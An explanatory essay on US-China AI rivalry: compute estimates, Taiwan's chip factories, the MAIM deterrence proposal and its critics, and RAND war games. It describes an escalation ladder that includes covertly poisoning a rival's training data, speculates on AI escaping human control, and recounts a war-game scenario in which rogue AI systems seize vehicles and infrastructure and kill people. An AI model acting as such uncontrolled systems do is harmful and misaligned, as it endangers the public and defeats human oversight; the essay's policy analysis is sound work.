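Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The 90% range for this estimate is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the top of that range is about 13% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Horinger also uses about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing, because its Huawei chips are less efficient.

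China has plenty of data center buildings, and it could probably rebuild quickly if a strike destroyed only the walls and the cooling system. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States, and describes Chinese developers adding 100 megawatts in 12 months.

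The supply of chips would limit how fast China could rebuild a damaged AI project. China has some Nvidia chips, but Huawei could not quickly replace a large loss. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, which together provide about 690,000 H100-equivalents, less than two-thirds of Colossus 2's computing power. By August, Horinger alone had used about 11% of that number of chips. Huawei's output depends on scarce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

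If an exchange of attacks destroyed one leading site in each country, the United States would lose about 14 times as much computing power as China, but China might need longer to recover. Colossus 2 has about 5% of the world total, which *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of an Epoch AI analysis, puts at 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026. If the Chinese government understood that its recovery might take longer, it would have a reason not to start such an exchange, even though it has the stronger motive to stop its rival.

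If China imported large numbers of AI chips, it would have a reserve in case of attack, and the American lead would shrink. Three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, a later model than the H100, would give it more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Nvidia designs chips and has other companies manufacture them, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC has begun to make advanced chips in Arizona, but its production is still centered in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory and which relies on American support for its defense. Nobody could replace the Taiwanese factories quickly, because a new one takes years to build and needs specialized machines and thousands of experienced engineers.

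The United States and China both depend on chips made in Taiwan. American AI companies get most of their new chips from the island, and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies want to import come from the same factories. China's electronics industry also buys many other Taiwanese chips. A war or blockade that stopped production would slow AI development in both countries, even if the conflict had nothing to do with AI.

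If the war closed Taiwan's chip factories, the United States would lose more new computing power than China, but it would not immediately lose its lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 100 units of computing power and adds 100 a year, while China has 10 and adds 4, which matches the 25-to-1 gap in production. If the United States could then add nothing and Chinese factories kept working, China would need more than 22 years to catch up at a constant rate, or about five if its production doubled every year. American data centers would still be running their existing chips, so a project close to success might finish before the shortage affected it.

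An attack on Taiwan's factories would therefore be slow to stop a project already close to superintelligence, though it could do great damage to one that needed several more generations of chips. The MIRI essay recommends that governments trying to prevent dangerous AI focus on chip manufacturing and large concentrations of chips, which are easier to monitor than progress inside a company. That approach would have to begin years before a bid for monopoly was close to success. If China destroyed the factories, it would also wreck one of the most valuable industries on territory it hopes to govern, and very possibly have to fight the United States.

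## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed deterrent

Governments might decide against a bid for AI monopoly if they expected rivals to sabotage it. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues based a proposal on this idea and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

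### The threat and the escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default condition of a race between AI powers, because it needs no treaty. Large AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage, so a government that seeks a monopoly has to assume that a rival will disable its project before it succeeds. Once governments recognize this, they might reach a stalemate that delays superintelligence and leaves nobody with a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the expectation of sabotage will make sabotage unnecessary, and they do not call for an attack on anyone.

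The threat to attack data centers predates MAIM. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on the most advanced AI development, with members willing to bomb a rogue data center, as David Abecassis recalls in the MIRI essay on MAIM. Yudkowsky's plan starts with a treaty, while MAIM assumes no agreement between rivals.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most severe:

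1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what a project is doing, for example by hacking a company's internal messages.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders tamper with the training data, the model or the chip supply, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** Hackers shut down a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant, and the victim knows it is under attack.
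4. **Physical strikes.** Missiles or bombs destroy data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state would move up the ladder only if the milder attacks failed. According to Abecassis, this would give the target several chances to back down and let the attacker find out whether a small attack is enough before trying a larger one.

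Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without human researchers. They argue that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. Most current AI research would not count, because people still direct it.

### Keeping the standoff stable

To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want the AI powers to agree on which projects are intolerable and to explain their escalation ladders to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want governments to develop better cyberweapons for disabling AI projects, which would make missile strikes less likely, and to build large data centers far from cities in case strikes happen anyway.

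Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from a data center that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually do the inspecting, examining a project's code on site and reporting only whether the project broke the rules. Human inspectors would be more likely to leave with the company's secrets.

The proposal's strangest recommendation is that governments leave their AI projects open to attack. This is modeled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their own missile defenses. A very good missile shield would have undermined deterrence and given the other side reason to build many more missiles or to attack before the shield was ready. Burying an AI project under a mountain could alarm rivals in the same way, because they would know they had to stop the project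 before the bunker was finished.

One practical weakness of the comparison is that a missile shield does little except stop missiles, whereas the measures that keep foreign saboteurs out of an AI company also keep out criminals and terrorists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that security would have to stop terrorists from stealing a model while still letting rival governments spy on the project and sabotage it. No company can easily let Chinese intelligence in while keeping everyone else out. Such restraint can also end, as it did when the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defenses.

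Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will be temporary. While it lasted, countries would grow richer from ordinary AI, and relations between the great powers might improve. The powers could then agree on how to share the benefits of an intelligence recursion and attempt one together, slowly and under international supervision. They would still have to stop any participant from taking the results and racing ahead alone, so the commitment problem would return at the most dangerous moment.

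Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. A defender of the proposal, replying below their article, says it is both. The forecast is that states can already cripple one another's AI projects and will have reason to do so. The recommendation is that they preserve this vulnerability as the technology changes. The forecast could be right even if the recommendation is bad.

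### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI monopoly |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Effect of the response | Punishes the attacker | Stops or delays the project |
| What the responding state needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | Early warning and sabotage that works |

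MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, whereas nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of punishment. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Khoja, a researcher there, describe MAIM as "preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. By the standard distinction, MAIM is preventive, because the rival is usually not about to attack.

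A threat of sabotage is in one respect easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotaging a rival's AI project gives a government the delay it wants, while destroying the enemy's cities gains it little once its own are lost. But sabotage may fail, and the attacker may have to repeat it for years, whereas a nuclear warhead is almost certain to destroy its target.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work:

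- a clear red line
- a visible attack
- an identifiable attacker
- forces that survive a first strike
- retaliation that is very likely to succeed
- weapons that do not escape their owners' control
- a shared understanding of all this.

They judge that MAIM lacks four of the seven (the red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and that the other three are uncertain.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so a state does not need forces that survive a first strike on its AI projects. It also does not depend on attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage may hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. They are right about both, but their reply does not remove the need for visibility and red lines, since a state that plans to stop a project early needs them even more than one that plans to retaliate.

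The reply is also less effective against Abecassis's critique, which tests MAIM against general conditions for deterrence. Most of these would also apply to an American effort to deter an invasion of Taiwan. The unwanted act must be impossible without crossing a red line that the deterring state has clearly explained and can monitor. The threatened state must believe that the deterring state is able and willing to act. The penalty must outweigh the benefit of the unwanted act, and the leaders who face the penalty must care about what they stand to gain or lose.

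### Whether rivals could see a dangerous project in time

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments that count only chips and data centers may miss better methods of developing AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

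As with nuclear programs, a government that tries harder not to attack a harmless project is more likely to miss a dangerous one. Suppose that one in ten of a rival's large chip purchases is for an intelligence recursion, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of those cases and 20% of the harmless ones. When the sign appears, the chance that the project is dangerous is only about 31%. If the government waits for a second, independent sign of the same quality, that chance rises to 64%, but the share of dangerous projects it misses rises from 20% to 36%.

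Arnold wants governments to track many more signs, including algorithms, talent and energy. This would help, though the signs would rarely be independent. A company building a huge cloud service for ordinary customers would buy chips, hire engineers and sign power contracts at the same time.

Spying on the company would produce better evidence, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to do it. They describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. Arnold agrees, but thinks this gives China an advantage, because American agencies would find it harder to infiltrate Chinese laboratories. Espionage can also increase the tension it is supposed to reduce, because a government that catches a foreign agent in one of its AI companies cannot tell whether the agent came to check on progress or to steal the model.

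Arnold and Abecassis worry that a recursion might move too quickly for a foreign government to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If so, a rival would have more than a week to detect and destroy the project. But a few months could still be too short if the rival spent most of that time trying to confirm its spies' reports.

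Inspections could reduce the delay, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls the argument circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but must make a believable threat to get them.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest treating a refusal of transparency as evidence in itself. If a company's government rejected every request for information while fortifying the company's data centers, rivals could reasonably suspect a bid for monopoly. This reduces the circularity, because anyone can observe a refusal. But AI companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to keep outsiders away from their code, so a refusal would be weak evidence unless other companies had already accepted inspection.

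### Whether the red line is clear enough

AI research can become automated gradually, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China should object if the United States approaches superintelligence this way. They call this the "salami slicing" problem, because a state can get what it wants through a series of steps that are each too small to fight over.

The most natural rule is to ban recursion, in which AIs design the next generation of AI without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja say rivals would clearly be justified in disrupting a huge fleet of AIs doing this. MAIM therefore does have a red line, but Abecassis argues that it is in the wrong place. A state that waits for full recursion reacts at the last possible moment, when only a few remaining human approvals may separate permitted automation from forbidden automation.

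An earlier line is harder to draw because AI abilities are general. A company that trains a model to write better software will usually get one that is also better at AI research. Abecassis adds that developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and that its abilities can grow considerably after the main training run. If a government forbade models above a certain level of research ability, a company could cross the line unintentionally and discover it only afterward.

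Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody outside the government knows how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws that use undefined words such as "reasonable" also restrain people.

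The power grid example shows that vague threats can work when everyone agrees that the forbidden act is hostile. That agreement would be harder to reach for AI, which can advance through gradual improvements to a commercial product. The legal comparison is weaker, since a court can decide what "reasonable" means, while the United States and China would have no judge to settle a dispute about automated research.

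Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to begin with a rough threshold and refine it through regular talks, and they concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work. With inspections in place, states could also agree on earlier and safer limits. This is probably their best answer to the problem of vague thresholds, but it depends on cooperation that does not exist yet. Without it, a rival would reveal its red line through its first act of sabotage.

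### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Governments now treat AI training as normal business and missile strikes on data centers as outrageous. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state would risk war to stop a training run unless its leaders were very confident that superintelligence was near and would be decisive. The threatened country's leaders might share that doubt and dismiss the warning as a bluff.

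Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials learn more about superintelligence, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also point out that cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology, so the means of sabotage may be ready before any leader decides to use them. This makes espionage and covert sabotage quite believable, but it is much weaker evidence for missile strikes, which a head of government would have to order personally and defend in public.

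A credible threat can still fail to deter a bid for monopoly if the prize is large enough. Suppose a successful bid is worth *V*, a bid that rivals stop brings a loss of *C*, restraint is worth *R*, and the chance that rivals stop the bid is *m*. A government that cares only about the average outcome will make the bid when (1 − *m*)*V* − *mC* > *R*.

If *V* = 100, *C* = 10 and *R* = 20, the government holds back only when the chance of being stopped is above about 73%. If the prize is worth 1,000, the chance must exceed 97%. An infinitely valuable prize would make the bid worthwhile unless sabotage were certain to work. This problem is smaller for nuclear deterrence, because any prize is of little use to a country that retaliation has destroyed.

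Abecassis thinks the threat is too weak because sabotage will probably only delay a project, as *Whether an AI project can be stopped, and for how long* explains, and a delay is a small penalty when the prize may be permanent dominance. The RAND researchers whose alternatives appear in *Ways to make an attack less tempting* add that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try.

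This objection is weaker for two reasons. Leaders often dislike risk more than the formula assumes, as Abecassis acknowledges, and may refuse a gamble that looks good on average. The prize may also be worth less than it seems. If a finished superintelligence had a 40% chance of escaping human control, and its builders counted that as a loss of 100, completing the project would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, or 20, which is no better than restraint even without sabotage. A government that took the danger of losing control seriously would therefore be much easier to deter than one that thought only about winning.

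Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government that refuses to stop. The threat would force that government to spend money and time on protection, and might push it toward less dangerous methods than a full recursion. Its behavior would also reveal its intentions to others. These are real benefits, but slowing a determined rival achieves less than deterring it. If the rival still succeeded, the delay would have helped only if other states had used the time to catch up or reach an agreement.

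### Whether the attacks would stay limited

A state that cannot reliably sabotage its rival's AI project is under pressure to make up for it by threatening something worse, such as an attack on the rival's power grid or armed forces. In the example above, if a failed bid brings a loss of 100 instead of 10, a 40% chance of being stopped is enough to deter the rival, down from 73%. Abecassis warns that such threats would turn MAIM from a fairly stable policy of denial into a much more dangerous policy of punishment.

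The milder options may also stop working over time. Barnett and Scher point out that victims learn from each attack and repair the weakness that made it possible, so a saboteur may eventually run out of methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, and a state could no longer start with a milder action.

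The target may in turn be able to deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that an American superintelligence was a smaller risk than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use essentially the same American threat to show that vague red lines work. If it does deter Chinese hackers from attacking American power plants, it also makes China's threat to attack them, one of the main steps on the escalation ladder, less believable.

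Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder at least gives them options between doing nothing and going to war. This is a good answer to critics who blame MAIM for all the dangers of an AI race, but a less persuasive defense of the proposal's own recommendations, because better cyberweapons and unprotected data centers would make attacks easier as well as smaller.

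The covert steps are also hard to use as warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja want a state to show its rising alarm through increasingly severe attacks, but a company that blamed covert sabotage on bad luck would carry on without realizing that a foreign government had warned it. To get the warning across, the saboteur would have to let the company recognize the attack or send the warning separately through diplomats.

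Barnett and Scher suggest that governments could keep an exchange of attacks under control by avoiding large jumps in severity, setting up emergency communication channels, and making clear that any strike would hit data centers and not cities. They still rate the risk of war as high in a world of mutual sabotage, as they do for an American national project to dominate AI.

### Striking first and racing in secret

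Arnold fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack, believes that being attacked would mean losing the race, and concludes that it must attack first. Nuclear crises can follow the same pattern, but the incentive to strike first is weaker here. A successful nuclear first strike would destroy the weapons the victim needs to retaliate, whereas an attack on data centers would leave the victim's missiles and most of its hackers intact. The victim could respond by disabling the attacker's AI project, which would delay both sides.

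That restraint would fail if AI itself became the main tool of cyberwar. A state that expected to lose its best means of attack along with its data centers would have good reason to use them first.

The temptation to hide a bid is more serious. With *V* = 100, *C* = 10 and *R* = 20, an open bid that rivals had an 80% chance of stopping would be worth 12, which is less than *R*, so restraint would be the better choice. If hiding the project cut that chance to 50%, the bid would be worth 45, which is more than *R*. MAIM would therefore discourage open bids more than hidden ones, unless governments had other ways to keep projects visible.

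Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy that would reject MAIM. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, fortify them, and make it hard for rivals to learn how advanced they were. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. They also doubt that the United States would willingly give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

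Hendrycks and Khoja think a hidden and heavily fortified race would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. Fortification would also slow the research, at least while leading projects need enormous data centers.

Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational, self-interested choice for both countries. Whether a game-theory model predicts a race or restraint depends heavily on the payoffs its authors choose, especially how bad they think a lost race or an uncontrolled AI would be.

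### A company that automates its research over 18 months

The problems of detection and red lines are easier to judge in a specific case. Suppose people do all the research at an AI company at first, and the company hands another eighteenth of the work to AI systems each month until they do all of it after 18 months. If the AI systems do their share in almost no time, so that people's work sets the pace, research after *t* months runs at 18/(18 − *t*) times its original speed.

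| Month | Share of research automated | Speed of research | Total progress, in months at the original speed | Evidence a rival might have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33% | 1.5 times | 7 | Company statements and published papers |
| 9 | 50% | 2 times | 12 | Unusually frequent new models |
| 12 | 67% | 3 times | 20 | Stolen messages, and chips moved from customers to research |
| 15 | 83% | 6 times | 32 | Internal records of who designs and approves experiments |
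| 17 | 94% | 18 times | 52 | Reports of unreleased models far ahead of any on sale |

In reality, a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow the later stages, but the pattern shows why gradual automation is hard to police. The company makes as much progress between months 15 and 17 as in the whole first year, although nothing in month 15 looks like a sudden change of policy.

In month 6, a rival would have no reason to do more than spy. Every large AI company would look much the same from outside, and most would be boasting about how much code their models wrote. By month 9, the acceleration might be public. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled matches this row of the table, though a model this simple cannot show how close the real company is to full automation.

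Month 12 is more dangerous. Spies might now have messages in which researchers describe leaving whole experiments to AI. An official who wanted to act could point to the trend, and a colleague could answer that people still chose the company's goals and did a third of the work. Covert sabotage would be tempting because it would be cheap and deniable, and officials could try it without settling that argument.

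The company would cross Hendrycks and Khoja's red line only in month 18. If the rival needs four months to discover and confirm this, and two more to decide on an attack and prepare it, it could act in month 24. If a full recursion takes a year to produce superintelligence, the rival has six months to spare. If the recursion takes three months, the rival has to act by month 21, so it must start its six-month process by month 15. At that point people still do a sixth of the research, and the company can truthfully deny that it has crossed the line.

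The rival would most likely begin covert sabotage between months 12 and 15, using stolen internal records and a forecast of what the company would do next. An open attack would be harder to justify, because the rival could not publish its best evidence without exposing its spies, and other governments would see a missile strike on a successful company that said its own researchers were in charge.

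Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a recursion would take months or years therefore matters, because a state could wait for fairly clear evidence if it took years. If it took only months, the official red line would have little effect on anyone's decision, because a frightened rival would have to act before the company reached it. Inspectors who had been in the company since month 1 could shorten the four months of discovery, but only if both governments had accepted them before the race became urgent.

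### Revisions and official interest

The essay by Hendrycks and Khoja is the closest thing to a revision of the proposal, and Khoja has said that it perhaps makes a better case for AI deterrence than the original. It is also more modest. In March 2025, the original proposal described MAIM as the default condition and as stabilizing. Six months later, the essay described the default as "unstructured preemption", which MAIM's recommended measures were meant to make more stable. The essay now used the comparison with MAD as a teaching aid, and Hendrycks and Khoja hoped only to hold off a destabilizing race for some years, until states could build a system of verification.

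These changes answer the critics who thought MAIM would work automatically. They also make the proposal depend more on talks and inspections, which brings it closer to the agreements it was originally supposed to do without. Barnett and Scher had already noted that mutual sabotage with good monitoring and limits on AI infrastructure would resemble their own preferred plan, an internationally agreed ability to halt AI development.

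Specialists still disagree about MAIM. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the debate and restates the case for MAIM as three claims that lead to two conclusions, so that readers can accept some parts and reject others. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) treats the proposal as an example of hype about AI and deterrence among people who work in technology.

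No government has publicly adopted MAIM. The closest step in 2026 was a report, *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. It calls on the United States to start preparing drills in response to China's AI development, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. The plans would include cyberattacks and bombing raids on Chinese data centers. Stokes calls the raids the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, as quoted in a French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*.

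The United States could prepare such attacks by itself, but it would need China's agreement for the inspections and shared thresholds that Hendrycks and colleagues consider necessary to keep the threat stable.

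## How likely governments are to attack

No government has yet watched a rival come close to AGI, so no one can reliably estimate the probability of an attack from history. Burdette and Demelash instead asked what makes preventive wars likely and whether a race to AGI would meet those conditions. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Contrary to the usual worry, they also find that a state would be more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

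### What would make leaders choose an attack

Burdette and Demelash's framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the paper:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well each form of preventive action would work
- what each would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

Leaders may think conflict is inevitable even if they do not expect an invasion, because they expect the rival to make extreme demands once it is stronger. Differences in the demands leaders expect help explain why some great powers decline peacefully. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war, partly because British leaders could live with American dominance of the Western Hemisphere. Chinese and American leaders have less reason to trust each other than British and American leaders had then.

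In this framework, an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. An attack is less likely if they expect AGI to spread slowly through armies and industries. For example, if an air force needed eight years to rebuild its training and tactics around AGI, its rivals would have that long to copy it.

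Even leaders who think AGI would be decisive will see war as sensible only if they also believe that the enemy is committed to destroying them, that force can stop the project, and that the fighting will not grow into a general war. It is hard to be confident of the last point when the target has nuclear weapons, and a general war could destroy the attacker as surely as the rival's AGI might. The low estimate of the chance of attack is therefore much more convincing if nuclear deterrence survives, as Fearon expects it to.

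### War and lesser attacks

Burdette and Demelash's original abstract refers to "preventive war". In the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they replaced this with "preventive military action" and "preventive attacks". They still call the probability of war low, but their comparison between preserving a monopoly and preventing one now covers attacks in general.

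A government can attack without starting a war, as the Stuxnet operation against Iran showed, so war can be unlikely even if hacking is likely. This brings Burdette and Demelash's view closer to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect rivals to answer any aggressive bid for AI dominance with sabotage. Both views would be right if sabotage were common but seldom led to war, but nobody has good evidence on how often it would.

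### Why the leader may be the likelier attacker

Suppose the United States builds AGI and its intelligence agencies expect China to have its own within a year. The United States might make its lead permanent by attacking Chinese data centers now. This could be more tempting than a Chinese attack a year earlier would have been, and the four variables suggest why.

The American government would already have AGI and could see what it did, whereas China would have had to act on a forecast. The United States could also use AGI to find targets, break into networks and defend itself against retaliation. It would gain more from a delay too, because a leader that sets its rival back by a year can spend that year moving further ahead, while a trailing state may still be behind after delaying the leader by a year.

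The formula for sabotage in *Why a rival's growing lead can make war look rational* shows how these differences combine. If *b* is the attacker's confidence that AGI would be decisive, the highest chance of war the attacker should accept is (*sbL* − *k*)/*W*. The figures below are invented, with *L* = 4 and *k* = 0.1 as before.

| | Trailing state | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attack succeeds (*s*) | 30% | 60% |
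| Confidence that AGI would be decisive (*b*) | 50% | 90% |
| Highest acceptable chance of war, if war costs 10 | 5% | 21% |
| Highest acceptable chance of war, if war costs 100 | 0.5% | 2% |

In both cases the leader should accept about four times as much risk as the trailing state. But in the bottom row, where a war might turn nuclear, even the leader has reason to attack only when it is almost sure that war will not follow. Burdette and Demelash's two conclusions are therefore consistent.

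The main evidence that a country leading in AI would not attack its rivals is that the United States let its atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 end without attacking the Soviet Union. The leader also has less aggressive ways to stay ahead, such as refusing to sell chips, and in an intelligence explosion its lead might grow without an attack. It would be most tempted to attack if it had a decisive capability but expected rivals to copy it soon.

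If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger of war would continue after one country had won the race. Another RAND paper, listed in Spanish as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, also examines how a state that had developed AGI would respond to challenges to its dominance, and treats the periods before and after AGI as potentially unstable. A trailing state that expected the leader to attack once it had AGI would have another reason to act early. If Chinese leaders thought the United States would then bomb their AI projects, they could not count on catching up in peace.

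The United States is currently ahead, so an attack to preserve a monopoly would probably be an American attack on China. Americans have also discussed such an attack most openly. *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, calls for planning raids on Chinese data centers. Stokes worries that China could reach AGI first through a surprise breakthrough, and he wants American agencies to work out now what intelligence they would need to justify a strike. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that bombing Chinese data centers over their possible future uses would be "the height of recklessness".

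### How beliefs could cause a war

Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers think AGI can do, rather than on what it can really do. Even if a disarming first strike were technically impossible, a government that feared one might attack to prevent it. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state in this position might feel it had to strike first.

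Suppose an American company publicly exaggerates its AI's ability to find submarines. Chinese admirals cannot test the claim, because the company will not let them see the system. If they believe it, they may send more submarines to sea and ask hackers to disable the company's computers. American officials who saw both moves might conclude that China was preparing for war. Both governments would be responding sensibly to what they believed, even though the original fear came from an exaggerated claim.

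The RAND paper on geopolitical risks notes that uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks to stop it. Much depends on whether a leader is more afraid of attacking over a threat that does not exist or of waiting too long. Memories of the 2003 invasion of Iraq may strengthen the first fear, and memories of a surprise attack may strengthen the second.

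People who think AGI will transform the world face a dilemma about whether to tell governments, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls a trap. Informing leaders seems obviously better than not informing them, but leaders who become "AGI-pilled", or convinced that the technology will be transformative, are also more likely to see a reason to attack. Clark thinks the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders become convinced.

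There is little reason to avoid discussing AGI with leaders, because they are hearing about it anyway. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". The White House now uses the term "Super Intelligence" in official documents. Advisers can still influence what leaders believe about AGI. A president who hears only that the winner will rule the world has a reason to attack, but might be more cautious after also hearing that nuclear deterrence may well survive, that armies adopt new technology slowly, and that an attack might delay the rival by only a few months.

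Early warnings are also safer than late ones. A government that learns about a possible danger five years ahead can negotiate inspections or build up its own defenses. If it first takes AGI seriously when a rival seems three months from success, it may see attacking and submitting as its only options.

### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND has tested how people with government experience might reason in such a crisis. In its Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 people usually play the American president's most senior security officials, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players receive a briefing on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss what to do, and then receive a second briefing on later developments. The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation. RAND's Rich Girven reports 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than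 1,400 hours of players' time.

The scenario closest to the argument about AI monopoly is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes it after six sessions. Participants first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company has crossed a performance threshold that it says represents AGI, and that the company wants direct government help.

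Participants had to decide whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. Many favored investing in American AI, relaxing energy regulations, and giving AI companies access to sensitive or classified data.

Their advice depended heavily on their beliefs about AGI. Those who thought it would give the first country to develop it a major advantage favored a more aggressive response and were willing to bypass the government's normal procedures to carry it out quickly. They also more seriously considered measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous.

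Participants also disagreed about which danger was worse, so they gave nearly opposite advice after the same briefing. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasized the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. This split supports Mueller's argument about beliefs and suggests that warnings about losing control of AI may have a different effect from warnings about losing the race.

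In another *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators establish that AI systems outside anyone's control carried it out.

Before participants knew who was responsible, they could not agree on what to do because the right response depended on the culprit. They considered an attack by China an act of war, and in that case wanted to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. But if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to stop it from spreading, and they could not easily do both. Fear of further attacks also made them favor more aggressive responses while they were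 still uncertain.

### What the exercises can and cannot show

A game can show which questions experienced people disagree on and what information they ask for. Smith and colleagues recommend games for problems like AGI, where analysts do not yet know which factors will be important. Girven says the purpose is to prepare rather than to predict.

The exercises are a poor basis for estimating the probability of an attack. Even if no group in six sessions had recommended bombing China, the true rate among similar groups could be as high as 39% (at the 95% confidence level). More sessions would narrow that range, but the players would still differ from real leaders, who would have weeks of secret briefings and have to live with the consequences.

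Current or former American officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. All the players acted as advisers to an American president. The exercises are therefore much better evidence of how Washington might react to China than of whether Beijing would attack an American project, the case most of the literature on AI monopoly discusses.

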